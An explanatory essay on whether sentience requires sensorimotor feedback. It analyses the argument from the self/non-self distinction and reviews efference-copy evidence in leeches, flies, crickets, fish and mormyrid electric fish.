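# Sensorimotor feedback, the self/non-self distinction and sentience

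## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

When an animal moves, it changes what its own senses receive. The standard example is a crawling worm. As the worm pushes itself forward, the ground presses and rubs against receptors along its skin. An outside touch on the same receptors makes the worm pull back, but its own crawling does not. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think this ability to treat self-caused input differently from input from outside is the root of the simplest kind of self. Some also hold that nothing could feel good or bad to a creature without this ability.

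The worm example comes from Merker (2005), *The liabilities of mobility*, which argued that consciousness arose in mobile animals as a solution to problems that their own movement creates. Vallortigara (2021), in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, quotes the passage, which says that the worm's nervous system "apparently" discounts the stimulation, because Merker was inferring a mechanism from behaviour. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, retells the case with an earthworm and treats the two kinds of skin stimulation as identical, which is probably too strong. Crawling strokes much of the body in a moving pattern, while a poke lands on one spot, so a worm might tell them apart by the pattern alone.

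Recordings from the leech, another segmented worm, give a better idea of what happens inside the animal. A leech's skin rises into ridges when its body contracts during a crawl. In *Phase-Specific Motor Efference during a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, Alonso, Sanchez Merlinsky and Szczupak (2020) kept a piece of body wall attached to its ganglion, the cluster of nerve cells that serves it. When they stimulated the motor neuron that raises the ridges, the cells that respond to light touch fired. When they did the same with the skin removed, the touch cells did not fire, so the excitation had come through the skin.

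They then bathed isolated ganglia in dopamine, which sets off the motor rhythm of crawling. The touch cells now received inhibition, mostly in time with the contraction phase, and it accompanied 82% of the 253 cycles they analysed. Cells that respond to firmer pressure, and that the ridges do not excite, received none. Because the ganglia had no skin or muscle attached, the inhibition must have come from the nervous system itself. The inhibition also seems to have a use, because forcing the touch cells to fire during a contraction cut the contraction short and shifted the rhythm. Since the recordings come from isolated ganglia, they don't show how much of an intact worm's failure to flinch is explained by this signal. They are also not evidence either way about whether a leech feels anything.

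### Input, feedback and feeling

Reafference is sensory input caused by the organism's own action, and exafference is sensory input caused by outside events. Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, stress that these terms classify episodes by their causes and are not types of sense organ. For example, a jellyfish has small gravity sensors around the rim of its bell, and their response is reafferent when the animal's own swimming tilts it and exafferent when a wave does. Receptors respond in the same way whatever activates them, and *Consciousness in active inference* gives this as the reason that telling the two apart is a problem.

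Many nervous systems handle the problem with an efference copy, also commonly called a corollary discharge, which is an internal signal that provides sensory processing with information about the movement just commanded. Crapse and Sommer (2008), in *Corollary discharge across the animal kingdom*, call the routing of such copies to sensory structures a ubiquitous strategy. Some researchers distinguish the two terms, but Vallortigara uses them interchangeably, and this report uses "efference copy" for both.

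Bidirectional sensorimotor feedback is a wider notion, a loop in which sensing guides action, action changes what the animal senses, and the animal's processing of input depends on what it is doing. The leech's circuits could support all three. Its touch cells can alter the crawling rhythm, contraction excites those cells, and the crawling circuit inhibits them while the contraction lasts. As an example of a system without the loop, Jékely and colleagues imagine an organism fixed in one place that senses ambient light and uses it to set its daily metabolism. This response does not change the light that the organism senses next.

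Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) treats the two parts of this definition separately. The first is phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like to be in a state, whether or not it feels good or bad. Birch admits that "what it's like", a phrase the philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous, is hardly a definition, but he keeps it because every richer definition builds in assumptions that part of the field rejects. The second part is valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience.

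A being could have phenomenal consciousness without valence. Birch cites Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka's speculation that the earliest nerve nets produced a contentless raw feeling, something like static on a television screen. If the static felt neither good nor bad, the animal would be conscious but not sentient. Valence can also occur with little sensory detail. Pain usually seems to be located somewhere in the body, but some people with sepsis describe a feeling of impending doom with no particular location. This suggests that an experience can feel very bad without giving its subject much information about where the body is or what is happening to it.

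Writers in this field often argue about "consciousness" without discussing valence. If phenomenal consciousness needs a sensorimotor loop, then sentience needs one too, because every sentient being is phenomenally conscious. But showing that pleasure and pain need the loop would not show that neutral experiences do.

### Four things called a self

Birch writes that sentience does not conceptually imply selfhood, although Birch's definition of valence contains the words "to the subject", which may seem to make a self part of sentience. The two statements are consistent because "self" has several meanings. The case for the sensorimotor loop depends on distinguishing four of them.

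The *organism* is the physical thing: the living body with its boundary. A worm is one, and so is an oak.

The *registered source* is whatever a control system treats as the origin of an action. When the leech's crawling circuit inhibits its touch cells during a contraction, the circuit treats the coming stimulation as caused by the leech itself. A self in this sense requires nothing more. Jékely and colleagues have a similar concept, the body-self, which is a body organised to sense and act as one unit through reafference. They distinguish it from both the mere organism and the conscious human self.

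The *subject* is the one who has an experience, such as the one who feels a pain. Philosophers call the most basic awareness of being a subject the *minimal self*. This is a pre-reflective sense that an experience is one's own, and it doesn't require concepts or a life story.

The *represented self* is what a creature pictures or describes when it thinks about itself, which can include a name and a past. Birch's concept of selfhood belongs mostly here, since he describes a unified self that persists over time and is aware that it persists. He thinks it conceivable that a creature with no such self could have experiences wholly in the moment, without memory or reflection.

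The oak shows plainly enough that the organism can exist without the other three. It is harder to tell whether a registered source can exist without a subject. *The intelligence-sentience orthogonality thesis*, an online essay on keeping such concepts apart, gives the example of a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The program acts competently in its world, and the essay assumes that nobody thinks it feels anything. This is an appeal to shared opinion, and a defender of the sensorimotor view could ask what that opinion is based on. The example does at least show that the two ideas differ, since people readily say that the program acts but still treat whether it feels as a further question.

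### The argument in steps

With the terms fixed, the case for the loop goes like this:

1. Separating self-caused from outside input requires bidirectional sensorimotor feedback.
2. Drawing that separation constitutes a minimal self.
3. Valenced experience must be good or bad for a subject.
4. That subject is the minimal self of step 2.
5. So there is no sentience without bidirectional sensorimotor feedback.

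Vallortigara argues for a similar conclusion in a different way. On his account, a sensation is a bodily reaction to a stimulus, and an animal feels it only if its nervous system makes a copy of that reaction and compares it with the animal's other motor commands. He therefore expects no sensation in animals that stay fixed in one place. His claim is broader than step 5 because it covers phenomenal consciousness as a whole. It is also more specific about the mechanism, since it requires an efference copy and step 1 requires only the loop. In his view, earlier accounts leave it unclear how reafference or an efference copy could give rise to feeling.

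The argument works only if "constitutes" in step 2 means that a minimal self requires the separation. If it means only that drawing the separation is enough for a minimal self, then a creature might come to have one in some other way, without sorting its inputs or having a feedback loop, and the conclusion would not follow. Let V stand for valenced experience, M for a minimal self, S for the separation and F for the feedback loop, and let the arrow mean "requires". The conclusion V → F follows from V → M, M → S and S → F, but it does not follow if M → S is replaced with S → M. The defender therefore has to rule out minimal selves that arise in other ways, and finding that every creature that sorts its inputs has some sort of self would not do that.

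A second weakness is that "self" may change meaning during the argument. The worm and the leech, which make step 2 attractive, illustrate a self in the sense of a registered source, while steps 3 and 4 concern a self in the sense of a subject. If the meaning shifts between step 2 and step 4, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if each step sounds true when read alone.

One way to test this is to use a single meaning throughout. If that meaning is the registered source, step 2 is close to a definition and hard to deny. But step 4 then means that a pain can be bad only for something that some control system registers as the origin of actions. That may be true, but it isn't obvious, and it doesn't follow from the idea of a bad feeling.

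If "self" instead means the subject of experience, step 3 is nearly trivial, since it is hard to make sense of a pain that is painful to nobody (though some philosophers have tried), and step 4 causes no trouble. But step 2 becomes the much stronger claim that a nervous system creates someone who experiences by sorting its inputs by cause. Inhibition reaching a touch cell at the right moment in a crawl is no evidence for that.

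The other two meanings of "self" also cause problems. If the self is the organism, the stronger form of step 2 is false, because organisms exist without sorting anything. If the self is a representation, step 4 is implausible, because an animal would have to represent itself before it could feel pain.

None of this refutes the conclusion. Birch points out that distinct concepts sometimes refer to properties that always occur together, and he allows that there may be no sentience without some degree of selfhood, but he argues that nobody can safely assume it. A defender can accept the difference between registered source and subject and still argue that being a subject depends on being a registered source. That would be a substantive theory and need its own evidence.

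The strongest version of the claim is that the registered source *is* the subject. If so, anything that sorts its inputs by cause is already a subject of experience, including a simple machine built to do so. Someone who finds that absurd can make the weaker claim that sorting is one ingredient of being a subject, among others still to be named. The weaker claim still yields step 5, but it no longer explains how a subject comes about, and that explanation was a large part of the view's appeal.

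### What "required" can mean

Even a sound argument for step 5 would not settle when the feedback loop must be present. The claim that sentience requires sensorimotor feedback has at least four versions, which differ in strength.

On the strongest reading, a creature needs the sensorimotor loop *at every moment* at which it feels. On a *developmental* reading, the loop has to run for some time while a nervous system forms, but the capacity to feel can then outlast it. On an *evolutionary* reading, sentience arose only in lineages of moving animals that faced the problem of sorting their inputs. Merker's argument supports a reading of this third kind, because it concerns a selection pressure in mobile animals with centralised brains. It does not imply that each descendant must face the problem afresh, or that no sentient thing could have another history. *Evolutionary pressures and a stable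 world for animals and robots*, a commentary on Merker, considers objections to the claim about selection and what the claim would mean for artificial agents.

The weakest reading is *evidential*: the loop is a sign of sentience but need not be a condition of it. Birch assesses other animals by signs of this kind, such as sophisticated learning, attention, working memory and planning. An animal that lacks one of these signs may still be sentient. Vallortigara leans towards treating efference copies as a signature of sensation, but he also holds that sensation is impossible without them.

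The strength of the loop as evidence of sentience depends on how common it is among non-sentient animals. Finding it in an animal multiplies the odds that the animal is sentient by the ratio P(loop | sentient) / P(loop | not sentient). Suppose the loop is necessary for sentience, so that the numerator is 1. If half of all non-sentient animals also had the loop, finding it would only double the odds. Crapse and Sommer call the mechanism "ubiquitous", and a mechanism found in nearly all moving animals does little to distinguish the sentient ones. The loop's absence would rule out sentience only if the loop is necessary, which is the point in dispute.

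According to step 5, the loop is necessary for sentience, so anything without the loop is not sentient. It doesn't follow that the loop is sufficient. A person could accept every step and still be unsure whether the leech is sentient, because sentience might also require something the leech lacks.

Studying animals that distinguish self-caused from outside input without an efference copy can show how much machinery step 1 requires. A system that made the distinction with no loop at all would refute that step. For step 2, the most informative cases are people who misjudge which movements or thoughts are their own, since they may show whether a fault in the sorting also damages the sense of being a subject. Step 3 is mostly a philosophical matter and depends on what makes an experience unpleasant.

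Some people report that their sense of self vanished while experience went on. Whether these reports bear on steps 3 and 4 depends on which self was lost, because losing the represented self would not affect either step. People who are awake but paralysed provide a test of the every-moment reading, but a less direct one than it seems, because a drug that blocks the muscles stops movement while the brain may go on issuing commands and copies of them. Someone who had never been able to move would be a harder case for the developmental reading. Neither case could settle the evolutionary reading, because all people descend from animals that moved.

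## Why can an agent not tell its own effects from the world's by sensing alone?

Step 1 of the argument, that separating self-caused from outside input requires a sensorimotor loop, rests on an ambiguity in what a moving animal senses. A one-line model is enough to state it. Let s be the reading of a receptor, a the animal's action, b the effect that one unit of the action has on the reading, and e the contribution of the outside world. Then

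s = ba + e

The receptor passes on only the sum s = ba + e, where a is the strength of the animal's action, ba is the reafference and e is the exafference. Suppose that s is 6 and b is 2. The animal may have acted with strength 3 while nothing happened outside, or kept still while outside events produced all 6. It may also have acted with strength 5 against an outside effect of −4. For any value of a, setting e to s − ba gives the same reading, so infinitely many pairs of a and e fit. A sharper receptor would not help, because it would only measure the same sum more precisely.

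The animal can resolve the ambiguity if it has a record of a and an accurate estimate of b. It can then subtract ba from s, which leaves e. (An animal that never acts doesn't have this problem, because a is always 0 and everything it senses comes from outside.) If the animal uses a wrong value b′, the subtraction leaves e + (b − b′)a, which is the outside event plus an error that grows with the action. It would then perceive the world correctly while it kept still, but would perceive events that were not there whenever it moved.

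Some people with polyneuritis, a nerve disease that can weaken feedback from the muscles, seem to mistake a change in their own bodies for a change in the world. Hoffmann (2018), in *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control*, describes patients who feel a wall give way slightly when they press a hand against it. Their muscles send back less feedback than the brain expects for that effort, as they would if the wall really yielded.

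### The turning fly

The problem is easiest to follow in vision, where an action and its effect can be measured in the same unit. Suppose, for illustration, that a fly turns right at 10 degrees per second in a still scene. The image of the scene slips left across its eyes at 10 degrees per second, just as it would if the fly stood still and the scene moved left at that speed. Now suppose the fly's nervous system predicts the slip that its own turning will cause and subtracts it from the slip it senses. When the fly turns, the prediction is 10 leftward and the remainder is 0. When the scene moves instead, the prediction is 0 and the remainder is 10 leftward. With rightward motion counted as positive, this is the model with b = −1.

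The difference matters to a fly because of its *optomotor reflex*, which makes it turn along with a moving scene. When the scene slips left, it is usually because a gust has turned the fly to the right, so turning left corrects the error. But the scene also slips left when the fly turns right of its own accord. A reflex that responded to all slip alike would resist every turn the fly tried to make.

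The German physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt made this puzzle famous. Their paper *Das Reafferenzprinzip* ("the reafference principle", 1950) grew out of a lecture at a symposium in Wilhelmshaven in June 1950. Researchers studying reflexes had asked how an incoming signal produces an outgoing one. According to Hoffmann, von Holst and Mittelstaedt started instead with the command sent to the muscles and asked what the central nervous system does with the input that this command causes.

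*On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation* (Heisenberg and Wolf, 1979) summarises an experiment in which the hoverfly *Eristalis* walked inside a cylinder of vertical black and white stripes. The fly closely followed the cylinder's rotation. It also turned without difficulty when the cylinder was still, although its turns moved the stripes across its eyes just as a rotating cylinder would. So the fly was apparently not relying on a reflex that simply stops all such movement, because that reflex would have stopped its turns.

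Visual slip still affects turning while the fly moves by its own choice, so the explanation cannot be that the reflex switches off. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested this by twisting the fly's head through 180 degrees and, as Vallortigara describes, holding it in place with wax. The twist swaps left and right on the eyes, so a turn to the right now makes the image slip right. If the fly ignored slip during its own turns, the swap would not affect them. Instead, the fly circled continuously, sometimes clockwise and sometimes anticlockwise. It moved fairly normally in darkness, which suggests that what it saw caused the circling, not the twisted neck.

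Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed that the nervous system keeps a copy of the motor command, which they called an *Efferenzkopie*, or efference copy, and subtracts it from the visual signal. This accounts for both observations. In a normal fly, the predicted and actual slip cancel, so the reflex has nothing to correct. After the twist, a right turn at 10 degrees per second produces a slip of 10 to the right, but the prediction is still 10 to the left, so the subtraction leaves 20 to the right. The reflex turns the fly further right, which increases the slip. Any small turn can start the process, which would explain why the fly circled in either direction.

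The American neurobiologist Roger Sperry made similar observations independently, also in 1950. He studied fish whose eyes he had surgically rotated and concluded that a command to move sends a second signal to the visual centres, where it compensates for the shift of the image. He called this signal a corollary discharge, which is a less specific term than "efference copy". "Efference copy" suggests a duplicate of the command that goes to the muscles, but a corollary discharge could branch off at an earlier stage of motor control.

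### A simpler explanation of the circling

The circling rules out a reflex that switches off during movement, but it does not show that the fly subtracts anything. Even without subtraction, a right turn with the head inverted would produce a slip of 10 to the right, and the ordinary reflex would turn the fly further right. The case for the efference copy therefore depends on the other observation, that a normal fly can turn in a still scene.

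A year later, as Heisenberg and Wolf recount, Mittelstaedt pointed out that this observation could be explained by the fly's own turning drive simply adding to an optomotor reflex that never stops working. This explanation requires neither an efference copy nor the feedback from muscles and joints that the 1950 model had allowed as an alternative.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that for every degree per second of slip, the reflex adds 4 degrees per second of turning in the direction of the slip, on top of the fly's own drive c. In a still scene the turning speed is a = c − 4a, so a = c/5. A drive of 50 then gives a turn of 10, so the fly can still turn by itself, but it needs five times the drive it would need without the reflex. If the fly has no drive of its own and the cylinder rotates at 10, then a = 4(10 − a), so the fly follows at 8. With the head inverted,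 each degree per second of turning makes the reflex add another 4, and the fly speeds up until it can turn no faster. The model reproduces all three of the 1950 observations, although the fly never distinguishes slip caused by its own turning from slip caused by the cylinder.

An animal can therefore behave as if it sorts its inputs when it is only overpowering a reflex. Measuring the reflex during a voluntary turn would distinguish the two explanations. The reflex should push back throughout the turn if the fly is merely overpowering it, but should not respond to the expected slip at all if the fly is subtracting that slip.

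Researchers could not settle this in 1951, because nobody could yet measure the optomotor responses of a stationary animal precisely. Heisenberg and Wolf later did so by gluing fruit flies to a meter that recorded torque, the twisting force with which a flying insect tries to turn. The fly could not rotate, but the torque signal drove a motor that rotated the surrounding scene, so an attempt to turn right moved the scene left. The experimenters could also break this connection and move the scene themselves.

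The flies often produced what Heisenberg and Wolf called torque spikes, bursts of torque that lasted about half a second and turned the scene by roughly 30 degrees. Heisenberg and Wolf took these to be the tethered fly's version of the abrupt turns that fruit flies make in free flight. The flies did not respond when the scene moved during a spike as it would in a real turn, but they made a fast, vigorous turn when it moved in the opposite direction. This response shows that they were not blind during the spike, and their lack of response to the expected motion is hard to explain if the reflex works against every turn. Heisenberg and Wolf attributed both results to an efference copy that suppresses the response to motion in the expected direction.

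The fly may suppress the expected motion by temporarily blocking one direction of motion rather than by subtracting a prediction. If the scene stayed still during a right-hand spike, exact subtraction would leave a rightward signal, because the expected leftward slip did not arrive. That signal should strengthen or prolong the turn. But Heisenberg and Wolf found that visual feedback had little effect on the shape of the spikes. This fits better with a block, although a slow reflex might also fail to alter so short a burst. A block would separate the fly's own effects from outside motion less precisely than the model describes, since it would also hide outside motion in the expected direction.

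### What the record of the action contains

In the model, a could be the movement that the body makes or the command that the brain sends. The two usually occur together, and physiologists long disagreed about which one the brain uses. Vallortigara lists Charles Bell, Jan Purkinje and Hermann von Helmholtz among the early writers who anticipated the efference copy. Helmholtz pointed out that the world seems to move when a person gently presses the side of an eyeball, but looks still when the eye muscles move the eye. He argued that the brain can anticipate the shift only when it has sent the eye muscles a command. In 1900 Charles Sherrington objected that such a signal was unproven and that muscles provide sensory signals about their own movements.

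In the opposite case, the eyes are commanded to move but don't. Hoffmann describes an experiment in which the physician Alois Kornmüller paralysed people's eye muscles and asked them to look to the right. Their eyes stayed still, so the image did not shift, yet they saw their whole surroundings jump briefly to the right. The subtraction model also gives a shift to the right. If the command is to move the eyes 10 degrees right, the predicted image slip is 10 degrees left. The actual slip is 0, so subtracting the predicted slip leaves 10 degrees to the right.

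This is better evidence for a central signal than the circling fly, because there was no slip for a reflex to amplify. It also counts against the view that the brain relies only on feedback from the eye muscles. Accurate feedback would have indicated that the eyes had not moved, so the scene should have looked still. Mittelstaedt himself accepted an efference copy in humans. In a later review of his own research, he says it lets us keep track of where a thing lies relative to the head while the eyes rotate.

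But a copy of the command is not enough by itself. Hoffmann points out that the command for an eye movement concerns the contraction of at least three pairs of muscles, while its result is a shift in signals across the retina. These are different kinds of quantity, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. He concludes that the efference copy must somehow contain a prediction of the sensory effect. In the model, multiplying by b converts the command into that prediction. An animal would need a forward model, a mechanism that predicts the sensory result of a motor command, and a single number could seldom do this.

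### How an agent could learn b

An animal might inherit a rough value of b, but bodies grow and muscles tire, so it would need to correct that value. It could do so by observing which inputs accompany which actions, but the resulting estimate can be badly wrong if the animal's actions are themselves responses to the world.

In another example with invented numbers, b is 1 and outside events have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The animal acts only in response to outside events, and each action cancels half of the event, so a = −0.5e. The animal then senses s = −0.5e + e = 0.5e, which always equals −a. A regression of s on a, which finds the straight line that best predicts the input from the action, gives a slope of −1. The true effect is +1, so the animal gets even the direction wrong.

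The animal could not detect the mistake from the data, because the line fits perfectly. If it then used −1 as its estimate of b, the subtraction would always give s + a = 0. It would attribute all its input to its own actions, even though outside events were causing all of those actions.

The general formula shows where the error comes from. When the data are plentiful, the slope is

b + cov(a, e) / var(a)

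where cov(a, e), the covariance, measures how far actions and outside events vary together. In the example this is 1 + (−0.5)/0.25 = −1. A simple reflex that always acts with a = −s would produce exactly the same data. The regression has therefore recovered the rule by which the animal responds to its input, and not the effect of its actions on that input.

The agent can reduce this error by acting in ways that do not depend on what is happening outside. If it adds to each reaction a random exploratory movement with a variance of 4, independent of e, the covariance is still −0.5, but the variance of the action rises to 4.25, and the slope becomes 1 − 0.5/4.25, or about 0.88. Exploration with a variance of 1 would give 0.6, and a variance of 100 would give 0.995. The estimate gets closer to 1 as exploration increases but never reaches it, because part of each action is still a reaction.

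An animal could do better if it kept a separate record of the spontaneous, exploratory part of each action. Given enough data, a regression of s on that part alone gives a coefficient of 1, however small the exploratory movements are, though smaller movements make learning slower.

Purely reactive behaviour is not always misleading. If each outside event ends before the animal reacts to it, and the next event is unrelated, then the action at any moment is unrelated to e at that moment and the regression is sound. The regression can be wrong when a disturbance lasts, as a steady wind or a rotating cylinder does.

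Real flies show a similar mixture of reaction and spontaneous movement. An earlier theory by Werner Reichardt and Tomaso Poggio, which Heisenberg and Wolf discuss, divided a fly's torque into a part driven by vision and a part treated as random noise. Much of that noise turned out to be torque spikes. Heisenberg and Wolf found no reliable way to trigger a spike at a chosen moment, so the spikes were at least partly independent of the scene, although what the fly saw did affect how often they came and in which direction. The experiments did not test whether flies learn anything from the spikes.

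### What this establishes about step 1

The model supports the claim that if an agent's action changes a sensor reading, and something outside the agent could have changed it by the same amount, the agent can't identify the cause from the reading alone. To do so, it also needs some information about the action and how that action affects the reading.

The claim holds only if the agent has a single reading and no prior knowledge about outside events. Suppose a second receptor responds as strongly as the first to the outside event but half as strongly to the action, with b = 1 instead of b = 2. If the first reads 7 and the second reads 4, the action must have been 3 and the outside event 1. The agent can work this out from its senses, without a copy of the command. It still depends on the relation between action and sensing, but that relation could be built into the arrangement of its receptors.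 Prior knowledge can help too. An animal in a place where nothing else moves could safely treat all slip as caused by its own movement.

The model is also simpler than any real animal's situation, because it treats b as a single fixed number and assumes that the two contributions add. Even a fly walking in a striped cylinder receives a more complicated pattern. Heisenberg and Wolf remark that researchers took 25 years to appreciate how complicated it is, and that von Holst and Mittelstaedt had interpreted the fly's behaviour without knowing this. Such complications make the prediction harder to compute, but they can also provide extra cues to the cause.

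A more serious gap between the model and step 1 is that step 1 calls for a loop in which sensing also guides action, and subtraction doesn't require this. For example, a clockwork motor could swing a camera from side to side on a fixed schedule while a circuit subtracts the image motion due to the swing. The camera would separate its own effects from the world's, but nothing it sensed would ever alter its movement. It could even learn b easily, since its actions would never respond to outside events.

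Step 1 claims that the separation is impossible without the whole loop. A defender could reply that an animal has no use for the separation unless the result guides what it does next. That plausibly explains why evolution would produce the whole loop, but it does not show that the separation requires it.

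## How do nervous systems predict the effects of their own movements?

A nervous system needs an efference copy, a forward model and a *comparator* to subtract its own effects from what it senses. The comparator compares the expected input with the actual input and passes on the difference. Few of the circuits that biologists have traced have all three. The simplest only make a sense less responsive while the animal acts, and they predict only when the self-generated input will arrive.

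A sense can also weaken during movement without any efference copy, because moving stimulates other sense organs, whose signals may suppress it. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes nerve fibres in the crayfish's visual system that respond to moving objects but stop responding while the eye moves. They also stop when an experimenter moves the eye, even though the crayfish has sent no command, so feedback from the movement must be enough to silence them. Researchers can do the opposite test by letting an animal send the command while preventing the movement, usually by paralysing its muscles or cutting the nerves to them. If sensory cells still change their activity in time with the command, the signal must come from inside the nervous system, as it did in the isolated leech ganglia.

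### A neuron that turns down a cricket's hearing

A male field cricket sings by rubbing its raised forewings together. The song is louder than 100 decibels at its source, and the cricket's ears are on its front legs. Crickets rarely sing with electrodes in their nervous systems, so researchers start the song by injecting a drug into the brain. Poulet and Hedwig (2003), in *A corollary discharge mechanism modulates central auditory processing in singing crickets*, found that auditory neurons fired bursts in response to the cricket's own song. According to Fukutomi and Carlson, the neurons fired more slowly than when a resting cricket heard an equally loud sound.

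A cricket's auditory neurons are inhibited while it sings. When Poulet and Hedwig removed one forewing, the cricket made its singing movements silently, and the inhibition still reached these neurons in time with the remaining wing. They then cut all the relevant motor and sensory nerves except the auditory ones. The inhibition continued in step with the song rhythm, which they could still record from the stump of a wing nerve.

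Poulet and Hedwig (2006), in *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge*, traced this inhibition to a single interneuron (a nerve cell that connects other nerve cells) on each side of the body. The interneuron does not help generate the song. Making it fire suppressed the auditory neurons, and silencing it during singing removed the inhibition. It inhibits both the auditory neurons and the endings of the fibres that bring them signals from the ear.

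This neuron protects the cricket's hearing from its own noise by firing each time the wings close, which is when they make a pulse of sound. The inhibition it produces should also reduce the response to a rival's chirp that arrives in the same few milliseconds, since the neuron does not subtract an expected sound. The cricket can hear other sounds while it sings mainly because the inhibition is brief.

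The song also disturbs the air around the cricket, which has wind-sensitive hairs at the rear of its abdomen. Schöneich and Hedwig (2015), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, tested whether the same auditory interneuron also handles this disturbance, since its branches run the length of the nervous system. Stimulating it had no effect on the wind-sensitive neuron they recorded. Inhibition reached the wind-sensitive cells as the wings opened, too early for this interneuron to cause it, so the cricket must have a second pathway. The cricket's nervous system therefore has no single place where it marks input as self-caused, which matters for anyone who wants to find a single self in such a circuit.

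### Flies that cancel a turn in advance

Behavioural experiments on tethered fruit flies did not show whether a turning fly subtracts the expected motion of the scene or just blocks motion in one direction. To find out, Gaby Maimon's laboratory at Rockefeller University recorded from visual cells that help to drive the optomotor reflex while a tethered fly beat its wings and tried to turn.

In the first of these experiments, flies faced an evenly lit screen, so they saw no motion, yet the voltage of the recorded cell changed with every rapid turn. Rightward image motion excites this cell. The cell received inhibition when the fly turned left, which would normally sweep the scene to the right, and excitation when the fly turned right. The signal therefore had the opposite sign to the visual response it would have to cancel, and it arrived at about the right time. Other cells, which respond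 to small objects, received their signal about 70 milliseconds after the wings moved, late enough for it to be feedback from the turn.

Kim, Fenk and colleagues (2016), in *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system*, extended the recordings to three cells tuned to horizontal motion and six tuned to vertical motion, and found that the signal's strength varied between cells. *Quantitative Predictions Orchestrate Visual Signaling in Drosophila* reports that the size of the signal in each cell matches the visual response that cell would give to rotation about the relevant axis, and that the cells stay sensitive to rotation about other axes. A fly could therefore still correct an unplanned tilt during a turn.

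This matching could arise without any calculation of what a particular turn will do, though it looks more like prediction than a simple block does. A fly's rapid turns are very similar, so evolution could have fixed the amount of inhibition each cell needs for a typical turn.

The signal also depends on the purpose of the turn. *Suppression of motion vision during course-changing, but not course-stabilizing, navigational turns* (Fenk, Kim and Maimon, 2021) reports that the cells' responses to motion dropped when an approaching object made the flies swerve, but not when the flies turned to follow a rotating scene. That makes sense, because a fly correcting its course needs to see how much slip remains. So an efference copy does not accompany every movement, but movements triggered by a stimulus can have one.

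### The gliding fish

Crickets and flies send their cancelling signals at about the time of the movement. This would not be enough for a fish that swims in bursts and then glides. Fish sense water flow with the *lateral line*, a system of tiny flow sensors along the head and body. During a glide, the muscles receive no command, but water keeps flowing past the skin because the fish is still moving.

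The equation s = ba + e fails here, because a is 0 during the glide while the fish's own effect on the sensors is not. The reading depends on past commands as well as the present one:

s(t) = b₀a(t) + b₁a(t − 1) + b₂a(t − 2) + … + e(t)

Suppose a fish's tail beat of strength 1 produces a flow of 1, and the flow halves at each later time step as the fish slows down. In still water, the sensors then read 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the nervous system subtracts only the command it is sending at that moment, 0, 0.5 and 0.25 remain, and the fish would sense a current that does not exist. The nervous system therefore needs to predict how the effects of a command unfold, even after the command has ended. Jékely and colleagues include this in their definition of corollary discharge, a pathway that tracks an animal's actions together with their predicted effects on its senses.

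In *Lateral line activity is attenuated during the glide phase of intermittent swimming behavior*, Lunsford and Liao describe simultaneous recordings from motor neurons and lateral line nerve fibres in larval zebrafish. The fibres fired less during swimming, and when the swimming commands stopped, they returned to their usual rate only after a well-defined delay. Lunsford and Liao calculated how much of a glide this delay would cover, but did not record from gliding fish.

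Either a forward model or inhibition that takes time to wear off would explain the lingering suppression. Distinguishing them would require knowing whether the suppression lasts longer when the glide does. Results from other animals are mixed. In *Xenopus* tadpoles, *Spinal corollary discharge modulates motion sensing during vertebrate locomotion* reports reduced lateral line activity in 22 of 33 recordings, and the activity often recovered while the swimming rhythm was still fading. *Lateral line sensitivity in free-swimming toadfish Opsanus tau* (2019) reports no suppression. The toadfish's nerve fibres fired more when it moved, and they still responded to a vibrating sphere and to the beating tail of a robotic fish.

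The glide is therefore a good argument that copying the command is not enough, but only weak evidence that fish use a forward model to solve the problem. Suppression in zebrafish may serve a different purpose. Flow sensors adapt to lasting stimulation, and *Corollary discharge enables proprioception from lateral line sensory feedback* describes how the efference copy adjusts their response so that the fish can keep using the flow it creates to sense its own movement. A fish that uses self-caused input this way has no reason to cancel all of it.

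### The learned negative image

The clearest case of a predicted effect comes from mormyrids, African fish that produce brief electric pulses with an organ near the tail. They use these pulses to communicate and to sense nearby objects. They also detect the faint electric fields of prey such as worms and insects, but their own much stronger pulses interfere badly with this.

The same command signal has different effects in the three sensory pathways. In the communication pathway, it briefly blocks the response to the fish's own pulse, much as the cricket's interneuron does. In the pathway for sensing objects, it strengthens the response in a window 6 to 11 milliseconds after the command, because the fish's own pulse carries the information there. The prey-sensing pathway needs a different mechanism because its receptors respond to each pulse for much longer. *Generalization of learned responses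 in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe* (Dempsey, Abbott and Sawtell, 2019) reports that they ring for about 200 milliseconds. A resting fish produces up to 5 pulses per second, and at that rate a block long enough to cover the ringing would be continuous.

Curtis Bell found the solution in 1981. He paralysed the fish with curare, which also silenced its electric organ, but the fish kept sending the command to discharge, which he recorded near the tail. An electrode delivered an artificial pulse with each command. At first, cells in the first brain region of this pathway responded to the pulse by pausing and then firing a burst. This response shrank over several minutes of pairing the pulse with the command.

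Bell then switched the artificial pulse off. The cells, which had not responded to the command before the pairing, now responded to the command alone. This response, called the *negative image*, was roughly the original response to the pulse turned upside down, so the command now caused a pause where the pulse had caused a burst. The negative image faded over the following minutes because there was no longer anything to cancel. Dempsey and colleagues repeated this kind of pairing and found that the response to an artificial pulse delivered without the command never shrank, so tired receptors cannot explain the result.

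The circuit that learns the image resembles the cerebellum. After each command, thousands of thin fibres become active at different delays, together covering the period of the ringing. They connect to cells that also receive the signal from the electric receptors. An unusually broad kind of spike in these cells controls the learning. A fibre's connection to a cell weakens when the fibre is active just before a broad spike and strengthens when it is active just after one. Biologists call this rule *anti-Hebbian* because it reverses the Hebbian rule, in which an input that helps a cell to fire grows stronger.

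If the fish's pulse excites a cell 50 milliseconds after the command, broad spikes become more frequent at that delay. The fibres active just before the spikes lose strength, so they excite the cell less next time. At a delay where the pulse inhibits the cell, broad spikes are rarer and the fibres gain strength on balance. These changes continue until the input from the fibres cancels the input from the pulse at every delay.

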